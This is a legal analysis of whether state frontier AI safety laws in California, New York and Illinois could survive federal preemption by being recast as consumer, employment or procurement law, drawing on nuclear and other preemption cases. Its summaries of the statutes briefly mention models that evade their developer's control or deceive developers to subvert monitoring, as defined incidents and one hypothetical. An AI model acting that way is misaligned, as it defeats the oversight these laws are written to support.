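# Basing state frontier AI laws on consumer, employment or procurement aims to avoid federal preemption

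## The state laws, and what a federal field would do to them

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The laws apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and xAI that train the general-purpose models requiring the most computing power. These companies must publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe and report certain incidents to a state office. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who raise concerns.

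Congress has passed no law of this kind. If it does, federal law could displace the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. One proposed defense is to base the same duties on another public purpose: informing consumers, protecting employees, or setting terms for what the state buys. How well this works would depend on what the federal law says. The hardest case for the states would be a statute that reserves frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempts no state law on the subject.

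### Three kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law, and courts recognize three ways in which this happens.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute which state laws it bars. When Congress deregulated air travel, it also barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). A state that capped air fares would lose in court. Harder disputes are about how broadly to read the statute's terms, such as whether a rule on lost luggage regulates services.

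Conflict preemption does not require such a clause. It occurs when no one could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, federal drug rules require generic drug makers to use the same warning label as the brand-name product. Patients sued generic manufacturers, arguing that state law required a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could not comply with both, so the state claims failed.

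Field preemption occurs when Congress has reserved a whole area to the federal government, either expressly or by regulating it so thoroughly that courts infer the intention. For example, federal law already required non-citizens to register and carry proof of registration when Arizona made violating those requirements a state crime as well. Arizona argued that it was only enforcing the federal standard, but the Supreme Court struck down the provision in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Congress had occupied the field of alien registration, and the provision would have let state prosecutors bring cases that federal officials had chosen not to pursue.

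Field preemption is distinctive because it can invalidate a state law that agrees with federal law, as it did in Arizona's case. If Congress copied California's rule on incident reports word for word, a developer could obey both rules by sending the same report to both governments. The duplicate report probably wouldn't obstruct anything Congress wanted, so California's rule would survive conflict preemption. Whether it survived an express preemption clause would depend on the wording, because Congress can bar every state rule on a subject or only the rules that differ from its own. If Congress barred them all, it would in effect be defining a federal field in the statute. Under field preemption, California's rule would be invalid simply because a state enacted it in a federal area.

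Field preemption would also displace state rules that are stricter than the federal ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, where New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so conflict preemption would leave the state deadline in force unless a court decided that Congress meant developers to have the full 15 days. Field preemption would displace that deadline, along with the state office's right to receive the report and the state penalty for failing to report.

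### What the three laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but then replaced the text through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. The governor signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, keeps the same structure and adds a yearly outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no state had required such an audit before.

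All three laws cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The definition of catastrophic risk is also common to the three: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

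- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how they manage these risks. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the trained numerical parameters that make up the model) and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

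Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report gives information that a product page might carry, namely the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

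Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The three legislatures exempted these summaries, and the incident reports, from their public-records laws.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow, because all but one of its triggers require harm. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control over the model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which counts without any harm if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

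| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
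| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Ownership filing with the state | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
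| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to report one would face no fine under them. Unlike California, New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current filing that identifies its owners and has paid toward the cost of running the law. That bar applies even if no member of the public ever uses the model.

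### The purposes the legislatures declared

These laws offer some support for the argument that they concern something other than safety. The California Legislature found that a transparent body of evidence would help protect consumers, and that greater transparency could advance accountability, competition and public trust. It put the word "Transparency" in the act's title, the main chapter in the Business and Professions Code and the employee protections in the Labor Code. New York repeated the findings on consumers and competition, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is in the General Business Law. Illinois headed its statute "An Act concerning business" and included no findings.

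Nearly all the other evidence weighs against a consumer reading. California's findings warn of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and state that the act "aims to address" catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), describes the required publications as "safety frameworks". The New York and Illinois acts have "Safety" in their titles. The Illinois act, SB 315, has no findings, but the Illinois Senate Democrats presented it as a law that makes developers assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. At the signing, the Daily Herald reported, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, spoke of "building safeguards, so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe".

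The law firm Akerman instead likens SB 315 to federal securities law, because Illinois does not decide which models are good or bad and leaves that judgment to the public and others after the developer makes its disclosures. The comparison is fair for the published framework but fits the confidential incident reports much less well, since the public never sees them.

Clauses near the end of each law show its subject more clearly than the title does. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on the same subject, which the legislature had to define and described as the "regulation of frontier developers with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". Illinois declared the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", which bars its cities from regulating them. Both clauses apply field preemption to local governments, and a federal lawyer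 could cite either one against the state that wrote it, as evidence of the field its law regulates.

All three states also let a developer satisfy the duty to report incidents by following a federal rule, once the state office has designated that rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. In Illinois there must also be a federal audit requirement, and New York still requires copies of the federal reports. A legislature that accepts a federal catastrophic-risk rule in place of its own comes close to conceding that its own rule has the same purpose.

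These clauses would not save the laws if a federal statute reserved the whole field. They offer a second way to meet a state duty, and such a statute would leave no state duty to meet. SB 53 even provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Severability clauses, which keep the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part, are more useful. A court that struck down California's incident-reporting rules could leave the Labor Code chapter in force if it found that the chapter was outside the federal field.

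### Where federal law stands in December 2026

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI. In a January 9, 2026 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the memo listed several grounds for suing, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. The order also gave other agencies related tasks, due by March 11. Only the Justice Department met the deadline, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted.

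The president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, but an executive order is not an act of Congress, so to win they need a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or the Constitution. Mondaq similarly notes that the task force's existence does not change what any AI company must do.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* described the move as a direct confrontation with the state. The department's complaint rested on the Equal Protection Clause, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains, so a ruling on it would not settle any question about preemption.

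As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, although a recent trial court complaint could have gone unnoticed. The closest case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, an objection that state disclosure laws could face whatever Congress does. The Institute for Law & AI warned that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would also call into question the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

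Meanwhile, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta based both a traditional consumer-law charge, misleading the public, and a safety charge, endangering it, on the same conduct.

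The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the House's current bill on the issue, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised on December 1, 2026. So no act of Congress occupies the field of frontier AI safety. SB 53 is in force, and the other two laws are due to take effect in January.

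### A new purpose or a new design

Framing means basing a legal duty on a chosen public purpose. A legislature can do this just by declaring the purpose, through a new title, new findings and a new place in the state's code. It can also redesign the duty by changing who owes it, what triggers it, who receives the information and what the remedy is.

California requires a frontier developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The legislature could reframe this rule by declaration, adding a finding that Californians need protection from unsafe AI products and moving the section into a consumer-protection chapter. The substance would stay the same, because the same companies would send the same confidential reports to the same office, and consumers would learn nothing from them.

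A redesigned rule might require a business that offers an AI service to Californians to notify affected customers and the Attorney General within 15 days of learning that the service has failed in a way that endangers those customers or makes its safety claims misleading. Customers could then cancel and recover what they paid.

| | SB 53's duty, with or without a new declared purpose | The duty redesigned as a consumer notice |
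|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Any business that offers an AI service to residents |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident, including one inside the company | A failure that endangers customers or makes a safety claim misleading |
| Who receives the information | The emergency office, in confidence | Affected customers and the Attorney General |
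| Remedy | A civil penalty, for large developers only | Cancellation, refunds and a corrected claim |

A judge would recognize the redesigned rule as consumer law even without reading the preamble, but it is different from SB 53's duty. If a model deceived its developer during internal use, before any customer had used it, SB 53's duty could apply, but the consumer notice probably would not.

Legislators can also change only some elements of a rule, for example by keeping the computing threshold but sending the report to customers. New York has already changed one element by sending incident reports to an office inside a financial regulator, but the reports still concern catastrophic risk, so this does not make the RAISE Act a banking law. If Congress reserved frontier AI safety for the federal government and exempted no state law, a rule with only a new declared purpose would survive only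 if the court accepted the legislature's description of what the rule was about. The redesigned rule could survive even if the court looked at what the rule does, provided that Congress had not also reserved consumer notices about frontier models.

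## How courts decide what a state law is about

Suppose Congress reserves frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempts no state law. California could still defend SB 53 by arguing that the act is about informing consumers and so falls outside the federal field. The defense rests on four premises:

1. Congress defined the field by purpose, so it covers only state laws that aim at safety.
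2. Courts accept the purpose that a state declares.
3. The declared purpose is credible on the record, meaning the findings, committee reports, hearings and debates behind the law.
4. The law has no direct and substantial effect on the decisions developers make about safety.

California's purpose would not matter if Congress had defined the field by activity, for example as all rules on training frontier models. Courts read the record because they do not take every declared purpose at face value. A law's effects can also matter, since the Supreme Court held in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that a state law can enter the field of nuclear safety through its effects as well as its purpose.

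Much of the case law concerns nuclear power, because Congress gave the federal government control of nuclear safety but left the economics of electricity to the states. Companies and states have therefore argued for decades about whether particular state laws are about safety or economics.

### The nuclear moratorium that survived

The best precedent on how a state frames a law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act left the state no power to do this, but all nine justices sided with California.

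Justice Byron White, writing for seven justices, explained that the federal government had complete control over the radiological safety of nuclear plants, while the states kept their traditional authority over electricity, including whether the public needed another plant and what it would cost. He rejected California's bolder argument that it could halt construction until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would fall inside the federal field, he wrote, so California needed a reason other than safety to justify the same statutory text.

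The Court found a purpose other than safety in a report by the Assembly committee that had proposed the bill. The committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related." It reasoned that plants had limited room for spent fuel, so without a permanent disposal method, storage would fill up, costs would rise unpredictably and some reactors might have to close. The text of the law matched this account, because California required only that an approved method exist and left the federal government to judge whether it was safe.

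The utilities pointed out that the moratorium originated in Proposition 15, a ballot measure for a similar ban that cited harm to California's land and people. Another provision in the same package mentioned public health and safety. White answered that voters had rejected Proposition 15, that the other provisions were not before the Court, and that none of this counted against the moratorium. SB 53 similarly followed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under *Pacific Gas*, a court should not count the failed bill against SB 53.

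White gave two reasons for refusing to search for California's "true motive". Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a court can rarely find a single motive. The search would also have been pointless, because states could already stop new nuclear plants one at a time by refusing each a required certificate on economic grounds.

The point about certificates supports state AI laws much less. Many states had regulated electric utilities since before 1920, and Congress expressly preserved their authority over the generation and sale of power in the Atomic Energy Act. States have no comparable history of deciding which AI models a company may train.

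White also stressed that California had not tried to regulate how anyone built or ran a nuclear plant. Such a rule would conflict with exclusive federal authority, he wrote, "even if enacted out of nonsafety concerns". This is a serious problem for SB 53, which requires large developers to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That requirement looks more like a rule about how to run a plant than a decision about whether to build one. Read literally, *Pacific Gas* gives more protection from preemption to a state that bans frontier training for economic reasons than to a state that makes developers publish and follow their safety plans, though a ban would face other constitutional objections.

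Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought the state's motive should not matter. He argued that the field reserved to the federal government covered only how to build and operate a plant safely, so a state could ban nuclear plants even if it did so because it feared a meltdown. Under that approach, California would not have needed an economic purpose in 1983, and a consumer purpose would not help it defend an AI law today.

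Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, approved of the ruling but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption. Later cases have not settled when a state law's purpose affects whether it is preempted.

### Fields defined by purpose and fields defined by subject

Purpose mattered in the nuclear cases partly because Congress had added a clause to the statute in 1959 preserving state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The AI statute assumed here has no such clause, so a judge would have to work out from the rest of the text whether "frontier AI safety" means laws that aim to make frontier AI safe, or all laws on certain matters, such as testing models, securing them and reporting incidents. A consumer purpose could help a state law avoid preemption only under the first reading.

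In *Arizona v. United States*, the Supreme Court defined the preempted field by its subject, alien registration, so sharing the federal aim did not save Arizona's registration provision. Six of the eight justices who took part voted against the provision. A new preamble about tax collection or crime statistics would not have changed the provision's subject.

A field defined by subject can also help a state, because the field has limits. Federal law controls how employers check that a new employee may legally work in the United States. Kansas prosecuted three workers who had put other people's Social Security numbers on their tax-withholding forms. The workers had given employers the same numbers on the federal work-authorization form, and argued that Congress had reserved the matter for the federal government.

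In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that withholding forms serve the tax system and have nothing to do with checking who may work, even if an employee fills them in on the same day as the form that does check this. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters on this point, would have held that Congress had reserved to the federal government at least the policing of fraud by people trying to show that they may work.

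Kansas won because the withholding form had a function of its own and its fraud and identity-theft laws applied to everyone, not because it had declared a purpose. A notice telling customers that an AI service has failed would also have a function of its own. That claim is much harder to make for a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic-risk incident.

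Courts also presume that Congress did not displace state power in areas that states have traditionally governed unless it clearly meant to. The Supreme Court applied this presumption to electricity in *Pacific Gas*, and consumer protection and employment are also traditional state subjects. The Court has declined to apply it where the federal government has long regulated, as with oil tankers in *United States v. Locke* (2000), but frontier AI has no such history of federal regulation. The presumption would be weakest against a statute that explicitly reserved the field for the federal government.

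### How far judges look behind a declaration

The U.S. Supreme Court most directly addressed whether courts should examine a state's reasons for a law in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, but Virginia had banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. Federal regulators control the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the resulting radioactive waste, but they have no authority over mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining to prevent the milling and storage. Virginia accepted that allegation for the purpose of its motion to dismiss, and still won 6–3.

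No opinion had a majority. The nine justices split into three groups of three:

- Justice Neil Gorsuch, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, voted for Virginia and warned against inquiries into legislative motive.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, voted for Virginia because federal law did not regulate the mining, and thought Gorsuch's warning went too far.
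- Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Breyer and Alito, dissented because a state may not regulate one activity with the purpose and effect of regulating a federal field.

Gorsuch wrote in the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that field preemption has generally depended on "what the State did, not why it did it". If judges regularly examined motives, he argued, legislators would turn from open debate to secrecy, and companies would want to question governors and legislators under oath. He also argued that courts could uphold one state's law and strike down an identical law in another because they judged the legislators' intentions differently.

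This passage supports framing less than it seems to. If only what the state did counts, a court would disregard a consumer-protection preamble along with any legislator's speech about bioweapons. That would protect California from what its legislators said in debate, but a judge following Gorsuch would still look at SB 53's operative rules, which require developers to report on catastrophic risk to an emergency office.

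Gorsuch also accepted that a court may examine purpose when a state prohibits something close to the core of federal power, such as building a nuclear plant. Ginsburg limited the inquiry to activities that the federal government regulates, and Roberts would have applied it more broadly. All nine justices therefore left room for looking at purpose in at least some nuclear cases. If Congress took over frontier AI safety, training and testing frontier models would resemble building a nuclear plant more than mining uranium. Lower courts would probably treat Ginsburg's opinion as controlling because it supports the result on the narrower ground.

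Gorsuch and Ginsburg also differed on how to treat matters that Congress left out of a statute. The Regulatory Review saw the real dispute in the case as the one between their opinions, and explained that Gorsuch would treat congressional silence as a deliberate choice. If Congress regulated developers' safety plans and knew that states required consumer notices, but did not mention the notices, a judge who shared Gorsuch's view would leave them to the states. The legal news site SCOTUSblog's *Virginia’s moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that the proper role of a state's purpose remained open after the decision. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so how the justices divided in that case is a poor guide to how a new one would come out.

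Roberts thought the majority had made evasion easy. He wrote that a state could defeat federal policy as long as it was "not boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute". He relied partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. California argued that it was regulating sales rather than slaughterhouse operations. The Court unanimously rejected that argument because it would let a state impose any rule on slaughterhouses "just by framing it as a ban on the sale of meat", a passage Roberts quoted in his dissent (FindLaw).

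Ginsburg answered that *National Meat* involved an express preemption clause, which the Atomic Energy Act lacks. A federal AI statute might well contain one. California would then risk preemption if it replaced a rule on how developers test their models with a ban on selling models not tested that way.

### Vermont's economic reasons

Vermont made an argument like California's in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013) and lost in the Second Circuit. The Vermont Yankee nuclear plant had a forty-year license that ran until March 2012. In 2006 the legislature passed Act 160, which barred any nuclear plant from operating without the legislature's explicit approval. The act listed considerations that *Pacific Gas* had left to the states: the need for power, the economics and environmental impact of storing waste, and the choice among other sources of energy. Federal regulators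 renewed the plant's license for twenty years, but the Vermont Senate did not pass the bill that would have let the plant keep operating.

Entergy, the owner, sued. The trial judge noticed that Act 160 told a state department to study "public health issues" without defining them. The legislature could also block the plant by doing nothing, for any reason, including one that federal law forbade. The judge therefore read what legislators and regulators had said in committee and on the floor. Vermont's stated purposes did not persuade him, and he found "overwhelming evidence in the legislative record" that concern about radiological safety motivated the act. He reached the same conclusion about Act 74, an earlier law on storing the plant's waste. The appeals court affirmed both rulings.

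California had a committee report explaining how nuclear waste would cost its residents money. Its economic case was also more plausible than Vermont's because the electricity market was different in the 1970s. The Second Circuit explained that a local utility then typically generated its own power and sold it to customers who had no other supplier, so those customers directly bore a plant's rising costs. By the time Vermont acted, plants sold power across state lines and Vermont's utilities could buy it elsewhere. Vermont's Public Service Board had called the plant an economic benefit, largely because of a contract for cheap power that ran until 2012.

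Defending SB 53 as a consumer law would require an equally concrete account of how consumers benefit. The public documents offer a clear benefit, since a hospital choosing between two AI models could compare what their developers have published about testing and outside review. The confidential incident reports do not, because no customer reads them. California could argue that officials would use the reports to protect consumers, but that protection would be against catastrophic harm, so the purpose would still be safety.

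The *Shumlin* decision matters most for New York, because Second Circuit rulings bind the federal trial courts there. A developer suing over the RAISE Act could cite it on how to read a legislative record. Courts in California and Illinois could decline to follow it. The Supreme Court's later ruling on uranium mining probably did little to weaken *Shumlin*, because Vermont had tried to stop a nuclear plant from operating, an activity the federal government regulates. Roberts also cited *Shumlin* with approval.

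The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported Entergy in the case, warned that a ruling for Vermont would let any legislature escape federal law with "magic words". The Chamber had an interest in the outcome because it represents businesses that often prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. Vermont's defeat also weakens the prediction that every state could avoid preemption through careful wording, at least where a court is willing to read the record of the legislative hearings.

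### When a genuine purpose is not enough

A state law may have two genuine purposes, only one of which falls in an area that federal law regulates. An example is the Illinois law in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), which required people who worked with hazardous waste to complete training, pass an exam and hold a state license. The law protected both the workers, whose safety federal law already covered, and the public, which a badly run waste site could endanger.

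Five justices held that the licensing rules' public purpose did not save them from preemption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Court would consider a law's effects as well as the purpose the legislature professed. A state rule that "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates worker safety counts as a worker-safety rule, whatever else it achieves. She wrote that traffic and fire-safety laws, which protect workers along with everyone else, would generally not be preempted.

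SB 53 is a dual-purpose law of the same kind. California could lose under *Gade* even if it proved that every published framework helps consumers, because each framework specifically addresses how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the federal workplace law in *Gade* let a state regulate the same hazards if it first submitted a plan for federal approval, and the Illinois rules bypassed that procedure. A court would have less reason to follow *Gade* closely if a federal AI statute had no approval procedure. A statute that reserved the whole field for the federal government, however, would leave states less room to regulate than Illinois had.

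The Court left more room for state law in *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015). Federal regulators control wholesale sales of natural gas between states, and states control retail sales. Businesses that bought gas at retail accused pipeline companies of reporting false prices to the publications the industry used to set rates. The false reports had raised both wholesale and retail prices. The companies argued that only federal regulators could police the practice.

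Seven justices let the state antitrust claims proceed. Justice Breyer emphasized "the target at which the state law aims", and the buyers' claims concerned the retail prices they had paid. He added that antitrust law applies to all businesses, not just gas companies. Justice Antonin Scalia and Chief Justice Roberts dissented. Scalia thought the target was irrelevant because the states were regulating conduct that Congress had placed under federal control.

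*Oneok* is good authority for suing an AI company under an ordinary consumer-fraud statute, even if the false statement also concerns safety. It is weaker authority for SB 53, which singles out frontier developers. A judge can see a law's target, in Breyer's sense, from how the law operates, so it would not be enough for a legislature to declare a different one.

A state also cannot avoid preemption just by using a general power. In *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004), which Roberts described in his *Virginia Uranium* dissent, a state had restricted police, fire and garbage services for a nuclear facility and removed limited liability from its owners' shareholders. The Tenth Circuit held that a state could not use its authority over such services to regulate radiation hazards.

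The AI laws' requirements differ in how directly they affect safety decisions. The duty to follow a published framework plainly affects them directly, because a developer that drops a test it promised to run can face a penalty. Illinois's yearly audit probably does too. Having to report an incident has less influence on earlier decisions, although a developer might tighten its controls to avoid having to file a report. Disclosing basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's languages and release date, has almost no effect on safety decisions.

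### Two states with the same statute

Two states could enact identical rules. Each would require a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to report every critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days, and would require the attorney general to publish a yearly summary.

In the first state, scientists testify about engineered viruses and models that escape control, and the legislature finds that the rule will help prevent a catastrophe. In the second, businesses testify that they renewed contracts for AI services without knowing that the models had failed elsewhere, and the legislature finds that buyers need this information. In this example, Congress has reserved frontier AI safety for the federal government and exempted no state law from preemption.

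| What the court examines | Authority | Rule with a safety record | Rule with a consumer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared purpose | *Pacific Gas* | Falls | Survives |
| The purpose shown by the whole record | *Shumlin* | Falls | Survives if the consumer evidence is convincing |
| The activity, then the purpose if the activity is federal | Ginsburg in *Virginia Uranium* | Falls | Survives if the consumer evidence is convincing |
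| What the state did | Gorsuch in *Virginia Uranium* | Falls if the field includes incident reports | Same result |
| The law's target | *Oneok* | Probably falls | Probably falls |
| The law's effects | *Gade* | Falls if the effect on safety decisions is direct and substantial | Same result |
| The subject | *Arizona* | Falls if the subject includes incident reports | Same result |

These results simplify the opinions. White accepted California's declared purpose only because the state had not regulated how plants operated. Ginsburg based her inquiry on the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, so a court might not extend it to a statute without similar wording.

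A court would treat the two states differently only if it examined purpose. Gorsuch thought it unfair that companies could have different obligations under identical rules. White accepted that consequence when he wrote that a moratorium based on safety would have been preempted. His position is defensible, because Congress may reserve one purpose for the federal government and leave the states free to pursue others. But the incident would be equally dangerous in both states, and the company would have to report it only in the state whose legislators had said less about danger.

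Judging a law's purpose also takes time. Entergy sued Vermont in April 2011 and won in January 2012 after a trial, but the appeals court did not rule until August 2013. Virginia won without a trial because the justices who ruled for it found its motives irrelevant. A state that relies on its consumer purpose can expect a developer to ask for drafts, emails and testimony, and a court might suspend the law while the case proceeds.

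### Could California rewrite its findings?

The legislature could delete the finding that SB 53 aims to address catastrophic risk and expand those about consumers and public trust. A court deciding whether to block future enforcement of the act would then review the amended version.

New findings would help most with a judge who asks whether the state has any credible reason other than safety. Virginia had offered none when its case reached the Supreme Court, and Roberts counted that against the state. California could explain how its law serves another purpose, as its Assembly committee did for nuclear waste. The explanation would cover who buys frontier models, what they need to know, and how they would use each published document. Surveys of business customers or evidence of misleading safety claims would make it more convincing than a new sentence in the preamble would.

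The 2025 findings would remain part of the law's history after the amendment. California would argue that, like Proposition 15, they should not count against the current law. The comparison is imperfect, because Proposition 15 was a separate measure that voters rejected, while the 2025 findings accompanied the same duties the state would now be defending. A judge who followed *Shumlin* would read both sets of findings and the debate on the amendment. Legislators would have to explain why they changed the reasons for a rule but not the rule itself, and saying that they wanted to avoid preemption would give a developer its best evidence.

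Supreme Court cases that did not involve preemption could support either side on whether a government's earlier motives still count. In *McCreary County v. ACLU* (2005), two Kentucky counties had been sued over their displays of the Ten Commandments and then adopted new reasons for them, and five justices refused to ignore the earlier reasons. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), five justices held that a trial court was wrong to make Texas show that it had purged an earlier legislature's discriminatory intent from a later redistricting law.

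New findings would not matter to a judge who looks at what the state did, because catastrophic risk would still determine what developers must assess and report under SB 53. The law would also keep its clauses that bar local rules and accept a federal substitute. If California deleted those two clauses, cities could pass their own rules, and developers could no longer meet the state reporting duty through a federal one. Removing catastrophic risk from the definitions would change the duties themselves.

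An amendment would also look less like an escape from a federal statute if California passed it before Congress acted. It would be more convincing if it gave consumers something new, such as public versions of the incident reports once the security risk had passed.

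## Public disclosure and incident reports as consumer protection

Only some of SB 53's duties give consumers information they can use, so California would do better to defend each duty separately than to claim that the whole act informs consumers.

This section again assumes that Congress has reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempted no state law. The disclosure precedents arose under several kinds of preemption, so none fits that statute exactly.

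### A disclosure law written for buyers

Frontier developers' customers include people who pay for a chatbot, hospitals that use a model to summarize patient notes, and software companies that build products on these models. A law written to protect these customers would require developers to disclose facts that could change what customers buy or how they use it, both before they pay and whenever the service changes materially. A hospital might learn before signing a contract that the developer had never tested the model on medical records, or that the outside evaluator named in the advertising had tested an older version.

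The state could enforce these duties through its law against deceptive business practices. Every state has such a law in some form. Broadly, a business breaks it if its claims or omissions would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something relevant to the purchase. The attorney general can seek refunds, penalties or an order to correct the claim, without showing that the product put anyone in danger. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or follow its framework even if no customer would have read it.

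In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies asking for chatbot safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter cited several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers. Such warnings protect users, but catastrophic risk falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

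| What the state laws require now | Use to a buyer | Consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | High | The same facts, shown before purchase |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Mixed | Test results that bear on the customer's own safety, data or systems |
| Role of outside evaluators | High, for business customers | Who tested which version, and who paid |
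| Framework: capability thresholds and risks of internal use | Low | None |
| Framework: security of model weights | Low | Security of the customer's data |
| Duty to follow the framework | Indirect | Liability for safety promises that mislead customers |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Moderate | Ban on false statements about anything relevant to the purchase |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | None | None |
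| Confidential incident reports | None directly | Notice to affected customers |

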